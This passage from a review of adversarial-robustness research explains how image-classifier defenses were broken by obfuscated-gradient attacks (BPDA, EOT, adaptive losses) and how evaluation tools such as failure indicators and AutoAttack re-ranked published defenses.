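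This attack reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training from 50% to 0%, or to 1% at half the limit. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which used adversarial training without thermometer encoding, scored 47% in the same study. Thermometer encoding had appeared to improve accuracy by almost 30 points, but the adversarially trained network that used it scored about 17 points lower than the one that didn't.

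Athalye and colleagues attribute the loss to the weakness of LS-PGA, the attack used to generate the training examples. Training against a weak attack therefore made the network less robust than it could have been, and testing with the same attack made it look more robust than any earlier network.

### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify an image. One of the nine, by Xie and colleagues, resizes the image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then randomly pads it with zeros to 331 pixels. An attacker who computes a gradient for one random choice learns how to change the image under that choice, but the defense will probably make a different choice next time.

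The remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017. Instead of fooling the model under one transformation $t$, the attacker tries to fool it on average over the distribution $T$ of transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a sample of $k$ transformations gives an estimate:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T} f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T} \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

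Averaging makes the sign of the measured slope more reliable. Suppose the true average slope of the loss for some pixel is 1, and the random choices scatter the measured slope around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. A single measurement then has the right sign 63% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. The average of ten measurements has the right sign 85% of the time.

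Xie and colleagues had tried an attack on a small fixed set of random patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy among images the model had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". If the padding can put the resized image anywhere in the frame, there are 12,528 patterns, and trying them all at every step would be slow. But an attacker can average over a random sample of patterns, and the precision of that average depends on the sample size and barely on the total number of patterns. Athalye and colleagues drew a new sample at each step and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten trials.

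They also object to treating a model as more robust because attacking it takes more computation. If an adversarial example takes one second to find on one model and ten seconds on another, they do not consider the second model more robust. PixelDefend had cited the computation required, along with vanishing gradients, as a reason not to attack its whole system.

The two strongest input transformations of Guo and colleagues are random and have no derivative. One of them, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Guo and colleagues had attributed part of the protection to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged over those choices with EOT, used BPDA to get each gradient, and made the classifier give a chosen wrong label every time. They note that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the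 defender implements it.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units inside the network, with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging ten gradients per step and reported 0% accuracy. Two years later, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) showed that the attack had been tested on a faulty re-implementation, which was weaker than the real defense, and that it did not work on a correct version. Dhillon had led the work on the original defense, and Carlini had helped to break it. A new attack using BPDA then reduced the correct version's accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion that the defense fails was therefore right, but for two years it rested on an invalid test. Dhillon and Carlini also caution that BPDA can make an attack worse, so testers can't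 simply use it everywhere.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN try to replace a suspicious image with a similar one that looks like the training data. Defense-GAN does this with a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a digit. To classify an image $x$, it uses gradient descent to look for the $z$ whose picture $G(z)$ is closest to $x$, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of $x$.

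An attacker could in principle compute a gradient through every step of that search. But the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, which can make the gradient too small or too large to be of much use. If each of 200 steps shrinks the gradient by a tenth, less than a billionth of it is left, and if each step enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 200-million-fold.

Reparameterization avoids the search altogether. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ has a derivative and produces only images that the defense's cleaning step $g$ leaves alone:

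$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

The defended model's output on such an image is $f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$, so the attacker can take the gradient of $f(h(z))$ with respect to $z$ without differentiating $g$. For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of $h$ is the generator. Athalye and colleagues searched for a $z$ that generated an image close to the original digit but was classified incorrectly, and they found one every time. The average distance was 0.0027 per pixel, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended network. Adversarial examples therefore exist among the images that Defense-GAN treats as clean.

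These examples still failed against the actual program because its search for the closest $z$ is imperfect. Even when the input is a picture that $G$ has made, the search often ends at a slightly different one, and the classifier labels the digit correctly again. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, treating the cleaning step as the identity on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 55%. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, with more success.

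In their conference talk, they named Defense-GAN as a challenge for others. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, in the 2019 version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), solved it by combining the search over $z$ with averaging over random noise:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(C\left(G(z) + \frac{\sigma\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\right),\, y\right)\right],$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $G(z)$ must stay within the permitted distance of the original image. An example that fools the classifier under many small shifts will presumably also survive the small shift that the imperfect search causes. Accuracy fell to 3% under the same limit and settings that had given 55%, and to 5% under the settings that Defense-GAN's own authors recommended.

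### The two claims that held

The other challenge in the talk was the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues had failed to break. Their attacks left it with 47% accuracy, slightly more than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, and later attacks have lowered the figure by only a few points.

Adversarial training adds nothing to the model that would block a gradient, such as rounding, randomness or an inner search, so PGD runs on it as it would on any other network. PGD succeeds on about half the images, which is some evidence that the attack is working properly. The inner step of the training is itself a strong attack, so a network that only stopped weak attacks would have kept a high loss during training and would have had to change. Mądry and colleagues had checked their network for all the symptoms of masked gradients that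 Athalye and colleagues later listed.

Athalye and colleagues add two reservations, neither of which contradicts what Mądry and colleagues claimed. Other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and a network trained against small changes to every pixel has only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways, such as large changes to a few pixels.

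Na and colleagues' claim for cascade adversarial training also held up, because they had measured a weak defense accurately. The method trains one network, uses an iterative attack to make adversarial examples on it, and adds them to the training data of a second network. The second network otherwise trains on single-step examples, which take little compute to make. Na and colleagues tested the result with Carlini and Wagner's strong attack from 2016 and reported 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015. The re-test gave 15%. At the same limit, Mądry and colleagues' network kept more than 70% accuracy.

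### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that authors could use to spot obfuscated or otherwise masked gradients in their own results. In each case, an attack does worse than an easy alternative.

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** Many small steps allow a better search than a single large one, so an iterative attack that does worse has probably got stuck.
2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker has all the same options and more.
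3. **An attack with no limit on its changes fails on some images.** Without a limit, the attacker can turn a truck into a dog, so the success rate should be 100%.
4. **Random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradients find none.** A tester can check this by trying 100,000 or more random changes within the limit.
5. **A larger limit does not raise the success rate.** The larger limit permits every change that the smaller one did.

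Some of the seven broken defenses had shown these signs in their own papers. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, as defensive distillation had before it. The detector showed the third sign, since an attack with no limit on its changes never succeeded. Defense-GAN showed it too, since an unlimited attack fooled the most vulnerable model on only 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%.

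Every gradient-masking defense that Athalye and colleagues knew of showed at least one of the five signs, but the researchers cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Many later authors still used it as a checklist and concluded that a new defense's robustness was real if it showed none of the signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did this and tests one of the defenses.

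That defense, parametric noise injection, adds random noise inside the network, usually to its weights, and learns during adversarial training how much noise to add. Its designers had reported that it passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues trained image classifiers with and without the noise on 100 classes from ImageNet. At a limit of 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy under PGD. The network with noise in its weights kept 60.60%, but only 44.50% when PGD averaged 25 gradients at each step, as in EOT.

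The same happened in all 16 comparisons they ran, across two network designs, two limits and several ways of adding the noise. The noisy network looked more robust than the plain one under ordinary PGD but less robust under PGD with averaging. On one design it trailed by only one to two points under PGD with averaging, so the evidence that noise does harm is weaker there than the evidence that it doesn't help.

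Popovic and colleagues relied on the original designers' report for the five checks, but their own figures show how a defense can pass the first one. The noisy network's accuracy was 71.24% under the one-step attack and 60.60% under PGD, so the iterative attack was stronger, as the check requires. The noise had weakened PGD without stopping it. The five checks are good at exposing an attack that has stalled, but a defense can pass them all if the attack makes steady progress in a slightly wrong direction. Here, only a better attack revealed that the score was 16 points too high. They recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist and warn that even the longer list may miss some obfuscated gradients.

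## Thirteen defenses that had been tested by their own authors, 2020

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defense papers with adaptive attacks on their own defenses rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the defenses had also become more robust, Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen that had recently been accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Ten of the thirteen papers reported adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses.

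Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, and where two relied on the same idea they took only one. The failure of all thirteen is therefore not an estimate of how many defenses in general would fail. According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), some reviewers had concerns about this choice. But Tramèr and colleagues published their results for every defense they selected, so they did not drop any that turned out to be robust.

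"Circumvented" can mean anything from a total collapse to a loss of about 13 points. The table shows seven of the defenses, all tested on CIFAR-10. All but Ensemble Diversity were tested at a limit of about 0.031 per pixel value.

| Defense | Score before | Score after | What the original attack lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (keeps only the largest values in each layer) | 50.0% | 0.16% | A slope measured over a wide enough region |
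| Ensemble Diversity (several networks trained to differ in their less likely labels; limit 0.01) | 48% | 0% | Enough steps |
| Error-correcting codes (many networks, each answering a yes-or-no question about the class) | 57% | under 5% | A numerically stable loss |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy (a new training loss) | 24% | under 0.5% | A loss that matched how the model picks a label |
| ME-Net with adversarial training (deletes random pixels, then reconstructs the image) | 50% | 32% | Averaging over the random deletions |
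| Mixup Inference (blends the image with random others) | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaging the gradient at every step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (a classifier with one detector per class) | 30% | 11% | A loss aimed at the right detector |

Adversarial training alone did about as well as several of these defenses, or better. The network behind Mixup Inference scored 42.5% without the blending, so the blending added almost nothing. ME-Net scored 32%, while the same network reaches 40% or more with adversarial training alone. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly with model size.

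### How a re-analysis proceeds

Earlier re-tests had mostly presented the attack that finally worked. Researchers proposing new defenses then copied that attack, even where it did not suit their defense. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this was part of the problem, so they described their whole process, including the failed attempts.

The researchers who retested the defenses began by reading each paper for odd results and for reasons its attacks might have failed. They found both in the paper on Ensemble Diversity. With perturbations limited to 0.02, it reported 30.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained network. One of its attacks usually did better than PGD, although the two differ only in that PGD starts from a random point. The paper had also run both attacks for only ten steps, which may have been too few.

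Next they read the code to see what the authors had tested. The Mixup Inference paper describes its adaptive attack in two different ways, and the code showed which one the authors had used. In another defense, a detector called Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the PGD code did not take the sign of the gradient. The gradient of the usual loss can shrink by a factor of 100,000 when a classifier is confident, so without the sign the attack hardly changed the input.

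Before trying a new attack, a tester should reproduce the score the defense originally reported. Otherwise a low score may only reflect a faulty copy of the defense, as happened with stochastic activation pruning in 2018. For ME-Net, Tramèr and colleagues reran the original attack and got scores of 35% without adversarial training and 50% with it, in line with the published figures.

They then formed a hypothesis about why the attacks had failed, and looked for the simplest loss that covered the whole defense. In every case, their attack was simpler than the one in the original paper. Turning a Weakness into a Strength had used an attack that added four loss terms together, which left little chance of improving all four at once. Another defense compresses images with a Fourier transform, and its paper had no adaptive attack. Including the compression in the gradient computation was enough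 to defeat it. The attack then needed to change 14.8 pixels in the median image, compared with 15 on an undefended network. The paper had claimed over 75% accuracy against changes to 55 pixels.

The attack also has to run until it stops improving. Against Ensemble Diversity, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps did not help. Three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original. That attack reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times reduced it to 0%. If they had stopped at 50 steps, they would have reported a defense that was weaker than claimed but still somewhat robust.

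They kept to each paper's threat model and contacted all the authors before publishing, offering code or adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results, and the other did not reply.

None of the thirteen attacks required a new technique, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such testing could not be automated. They also state an informal rule that for any attack, somebody can build a non-robust defense that stops it, so surviving an attack designed for an older defense is only a sanity check.

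### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) masked gradients on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, whereas most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident. They knew that Athalye and colleagues had defeated the 2018 defenses by approximating the missing gradients, and they wanted a network whose gradients nobody could approximate.

They change the activation function, which determines the values one layer of a network passes to the next. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. k-Winners-Take-All keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version Tramèr and colleagues tested, $k$ is a tenth of the layer's size.

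Suppose a layer has four values, 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 0.50, and $k$ is 2. The layer passes on 3.00 and 2.01. If a tiny change to the image raises 2.00 to 2.02, the layer passes on 3.00 and 2.02 instead. If the next layer multiplies the second value by 4 and the third by −4, their combined contribution jumps from 8.04 to −8.08. A deep network has many such jumps, and its loss resembles an uneven staircase with extremely narrow steps. The gradient gives the slope of the step the image is on, which may be unrelated to whether the staircase goes up or down.

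Xiao and colleagues proved that as a layer with random weights gets wider, a smaller change to its input will almost certainly alter which values it keeps. They also argued that BPDA would fail because an attacker would have to replace the activation function with a smooth stand-in at every layer, and the errors would accumulate.

In Xiao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network scored 0% with ReLU and 13.1% with the new function. With adversarial training, the scores were 43.6% and 50.7%, though Tramèr and colleagues give the second as 50.0%. Xiao and colleagues also looked for one of the warning signs from 2018, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones, and did not find it.

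Xiao and colleagues had missed it because their black-box attacks, which all relied on transfer from another network, were too weak. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a claim of 50%. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that queries the defended network and uses its answers. They had also run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without repeating them from other starting points.

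Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how the network's outputs changed as they moved away from an unaltered image in a random direction, and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1%. This suggested measuring the slope over a much larger region. An attacker can do this by replacing the loss at a single point with its average over random changes $\delta$:

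$$\bar{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2)}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

This average is smooth even if $L$ has many jumps, because moving $x$ slightly only shifts the region over which the attacker averages. Tramèr and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 8/255, as large as the permitted change, and used 20,000 random changes to estimate the slope at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. (They had planned to compare the loss at the sampled points, which takes the jumps into account, but the formula in their paper averages gradients.) Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

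The adversarially trained network had scored 43.6% with ReLU in the original tests, so the new activation function seems to have removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. This probably happened for the same reason as with thermometer encoding, since the jumps that stalled the attack in testing would also have stalled it in training.

### Classifiers with a detector

*The Odds are Odd* (2019) proposes a detector based on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary images. Let $y$ be the label that the classifier gives to an image $x$, $i$ any other class, and $z$ the logits. The detector computes

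$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \big[z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\big],$$

where $\delta$ is random noise. The first bracket is the lead of the chosen label over class $i$, and the second is the average lead once noise is added. The difference is the part of the lead that noise destroys. If it exceeds a threshold for any class, the detector rejects the image.

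An example with invented numbers shows why this stopped the usual attacks. An ordinary photograph of a dog might have a lead of 10 for "dog", which noise reduces to 9, a drop of 1. PGD pushes the wrong label as far ahead as it can, perhaps to a lead of 40, which noise reduces to 15, a drop of 25. An attack that looks for the smallest change, such as Carlini and Wagner's, stops as soon as the wrong label is barely ahead, perhaps by 0.5. Noise then puts the true label 5 ahead, a drop of 5.5. Rejecting any input whose lead drops by more than 3 would catch both attacks and accept the photograph.

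The detector's designers tried an adaptive attack, PGD averaged over the noise with EOT. Averaging makes the wrong label survive noise better, but PGD still makes the classifier far more confident than it is on ordinary images, and the detector picks that up. To evade the detector, the attack needed to produce a wrong label with ordinary confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and minimized $\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$ over the allowed changes to give the attacked image $x'$ the same logits. This fooled the classifier every time. The designers had claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of attacks at a limit of 8/255. Against this attack, it caught 17% with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary images by mistake.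 *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) had independently presented a very similar attack.

The attack would probably work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, because its logits are harder to match. Tramèr and colleagues left open how well the detector would perform on top of such a classifier.

Asymmetrical adversarial training, a harder case, adds a separate detector for each class to an ordinary classifier. If the classifier says "dog", only the dog detector examines the image, and it rejects the image if its score is too low. The designers trained the detectors on adversarial examples and attacked the whole system with a loss made for it. Tramèr and colleagues thought the designers "seemed to have done everything right" and at first expected the defense to hold.

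The second half of the designers' attack was flawed. Once the classifier was wrong, the attack raised the highest score among all the detectors except the one for the true class. If the classifier now labeled a picture of a truck "dog", the attack might raise the score of the cat detector, which does not affect the outcome. The attack could therefore use up its permitted change without getting closer to success.

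Tramèr and colleagues picked a wrong class, made the classifier choose it, and raised the score of that class's detector. They did this for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the attack that worked best. With thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In a second version of the defense, where the detectors themselves choose the label, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

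Neither score reached zero, so a better attack might lower them further. Tramèr and colleagues thought a large drop unlikely because nothing in the defense's design suggested masked gradients, their own attack was simple, and doubling the steps and using ten restarts reduced accuracy by only one more point.

### Testing the attack

Later researchers developed ways to test the attack itself. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues do this by monitoring the attack as it runs. They define six indicators of failure, each with a suggested repair.

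| What the indicator detects | Repair |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Approximate it with BPDA |
| The loss varies by 10% or more between nearly identical images | Average over random changes, as in EOT |
| The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that fails | Return the best image found |
| The loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
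| The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| An attack with no limit on its changes fails | Choose a different loss |

The tester checks the first two on a few images before starting, because running an attack without a usable gradient wastes time. The next three apply after the attack has run. If the attack still fails and none of them has given a warning, the tester tries an attack without limits.

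The third fault is a programming error. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD implementations in the four most widely used attack libraries, so authors who used standard software as intended could still miss adversarial examples that the software had found. Implementation problems seem to be common. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that only very few outperformed the rest. It also found that errors kept many from finding better solutions or from running at all.

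Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses whose scores they knew were misleading, using 100 images each. Every original attack triggered a warning from at least one indicator. Repairing the attacks reduced accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation and from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All. The repaired attack on k-Winners-Take-All still triggered warnings from two indicators, so a better attack might lower the 9% too. The indicators gave no warnings for two models with sound evaluations, one undefended and one adversarially trained.

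Pintor and colleagues then examined six respected defenses, five of them from RobustBench. In all six, attacks with no limit on how much they could change an image still failed on some of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable, but they did not produce stronger attacks, so it remained unclear whether the robustness scores were too high. They also caution that an attack can pass all six checks and still be weaker than one that nobody has tried.

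Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, took a more direct approach. They plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the defended model and check whether the attack finds it. For a typical classifier, the test works like this:

1. Take a test image and keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Draw 999 random changes well inside the permitted limit and one at its edge.
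3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it gives the original image and the 999 inner points one label and the edge point the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network. It succeeds if it finds any permitted change that gets the second label, and the edge point guarantees that there is one.

Zimmermann and colleagues repeat this for 512 images and require a success rate of at least 95%. They also try random guessing, because if guessing succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be good evidence about the attack. A failed test means that the published score is no reason to believe in the defense, but it does not show that the defense is weak.

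Detectors need two versions of the test. In one, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the other, one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but will probably not pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defenses, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had also studied. The original attacks failed the test for eleven of the thirteen. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and the test led Zimmermann's group to break the other two. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. With the error corrected and the number of steps increased from 20 to 75, the attack passed every time, and the defense's accuracy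 fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense, a detector by Yang and colleagues, fell from 99% to below 12% under an attack that took the detector into account.

Two flawed evaluations also passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the label the classifier had predicted instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test cannot reveal this error because the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered images. In the other, random guessing found the planted example more than 75% of the time. For four defenses, even the attacks that had broken them failed the test, which suggests that stronger attacks exist.

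### Why authors' own tests fall short

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the thirteen defenses, Carlini (2020) admits to having expected the answer to be "undeniably". Carlini saw progress in the fact that people were at least trying to attack their own defenses, but worried that the defenses failed in the same way as before. They usually made gradient descent difficult, even though their papers included long arguments that this was not happening. Carlini gives three explanations.

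One explanation is that good testing is difficult, especially for people trained in machine learning rather than security. The original evaluation of asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, used a sensible attack with a subtle flaw that experts noticed only on a closer look. The errors in the standard attack libraries are further evidence of this difficulty. But difficulty does not explain everything. Running an attack for 250 steps instead of ten takes no special expertise, and three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive attack.

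Carlini also points to a shortage of qualified reviewers. Between 50 and 100 defenses had been submitted to each of the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, so some were likely to reach reviewers who could not judge the tests. Even if most reviewing is good, several flawed papers can get through. If each of 75 flawed papers had a 5% chance of getting only unqualified reviewers, about four would get through on average, and the chance of at least one getting through would be 98%. The 5% is an assumption, as Carlini gives no data on reviewers' expertise. The best evidence for his point is that all thirteen papers had passed peer review at these conferences. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), who claims a long record in security research, wrote that the study showed the low quality of accepted defense papers.

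The remaining explanation is incentives. Someone who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Carlini doesn't think authors test badly on purpose. They have limited time, nobody requires them to spend it on strong attacks, and a successful attack would make their paper unpublishable.

This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. All thirteen defenses were less robust than their papers had reported, as one would expect if authors stop attacking too early. But selection could produce the same pattern without such an incentive. If authors' attacks vary in strength, those who happen to use weak ones will report the highest scores, and conferences will tend to accept their papers. The authors' openness also counts against deliberate carelessness. All thirteen groups published their code or supplied it on request,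 whereas in 2017 Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of ten detectors.

People who test other researchers' defenses can also be criticized for using existing techniques. One NeurIPS reviewer listed this as a weakness of the study. Tramèr and colleagues considered the success of existing techniques one of their main findings, because it meant that the original authors could have found the same attacks.

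Carlini adds that reviewers seem to want very high accuracy under every threat model, and turn down good papers that claim less. Carlini thinks any paper that claims strong results under all of them is wrong. Conferences would do better to accept defenses with modest, carefully tested claims about a restricted attacker.

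## A standard attack and a public leaderboard, 2020 to 2026

Good tests take time and skill, and Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate them. In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020) automated a good part of the work in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run on an image classifier without choosing any settings. They wanted it to be the minimum test for any new defense, though they did not present it as the best possible attack. They had noticed that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines could test their defenses incorrectly, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each defense.

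### Four attacks without settings

PGD's results depend heavily on its step size, and the best step size differs from one model to the next. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps twice the size of the permitted change, enough to cross the whole permitted range at once, and shortens them when progress slows.

In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Between steps 22 and 41, for example, at least 15 of the 19 steps have to raise the loss to avoid this. It also halves the step size if the best loss so far has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then, which gets the search out of cycles. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far.

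Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models, giving each attack the same number of steps. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models whose defenses mask gradients, where PGD did best with extremely large steps. They suspect that such steps amount to an informed random search.

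Their other change concerns the loss. The usual one, cross-entropy, depends on probabilities, so its gradient vanishes when a network's logits are very large, as happened with defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids probabilities but still changes with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divide the scale out. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

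where $z_y$ is the logit of the right class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose a network gives a picture of a truck the logits 5 for "truck", 3 for "ship" and 1 for "dog", and lower ones for everything else. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If another network's logits are 100 times as large, its labels are the same and so is the loss. The loss rises above zero only when the label is wrong. The denominator can't use the second-largest logit, because the loss would then be −1 for every correctly labelled image and the attack would have no direction to follow.

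AutoAttack runs four attacks in order:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a version of DLR that aims at a chosen wrong class. It runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
3. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, with the same nine targets.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that help. It may query the model 5,000 times per image.

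An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is the image-by-image count that Goodfellow had recommended in 2018. The results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why Croce and Hein wanted attacks of different kinds:

| Accuracy left by | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
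| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, without adversarial training | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The k-Winners-Take-All network's accuracy under FAB was 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images, so FAB did not fool it on a single image. Across the study, Auto-PGD with DLR was always less than 12 percentage points worse than the best attack on the same model, while each of the other three attacks was at least 59 points worse on some model.

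### How the ranking changed

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, most of them from recent conference papers. It gave a lower score than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the original score was 52.81% and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. The original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

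They also tested nine randomized models, averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. All nine scores fell, seven by more than 10 points. Using 1,000 steps of an attack with BPDA, *ME-Net* (2019) had reported 52.8% for its defense combined with adversarial training and 45.0% for adversarial training alone. AutoAttack reduced the 52.8% to 26.3%.

Because all these models had scores from the same attack, Croce and Hein could also compare them. Twenty-five were CIFAR-10 models with a limit of 8/255. The table shows the nine with the highest reported scores, and the network of Mądry and colleagues.

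| Model | Reported score | Rank | AutoAttack score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, first version | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabeled images | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second version | 58.6% | 5 | 29.35% | 21 |
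| Adversarial training, stopped early | 58% | 6 | 53.42% | 4 |
| Adversarial training after pre-training on other images | 57.4% | 7 | 54.92% | 3 |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 8 | 34.22% | 19 |
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 56.30% | 9 | 56.03% | 2 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Sixteen of these models improved on the network of Mądry and colleagues according to their reported scores, but only nine did under AutoAttack. The five models in the table that lost more than 20 points had also seemed to avoid the loss of some accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training usually causes. They labelled 90% to 93% of such images correctly, more than any of the models that now rank in the top 15.

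Two of those five, including the one with the highest reported score, came from papers that ICLR had rejected. The other three came from papers accepted at leading conferences, so peer review had caught only some of the problem.

A careful test could also make a good defense look worse than its rivals. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that the model now in ninth place kept 63.65% accuracy under an iterated version of FGSM, 61.10% under PGD, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn with 20 restarts per class. The last figure was almost right, since AutoAttack lowered it by only 0.27 points. If the paper had stopped at PGD, as many others did, the model would have ranked fourth instead of ninth.

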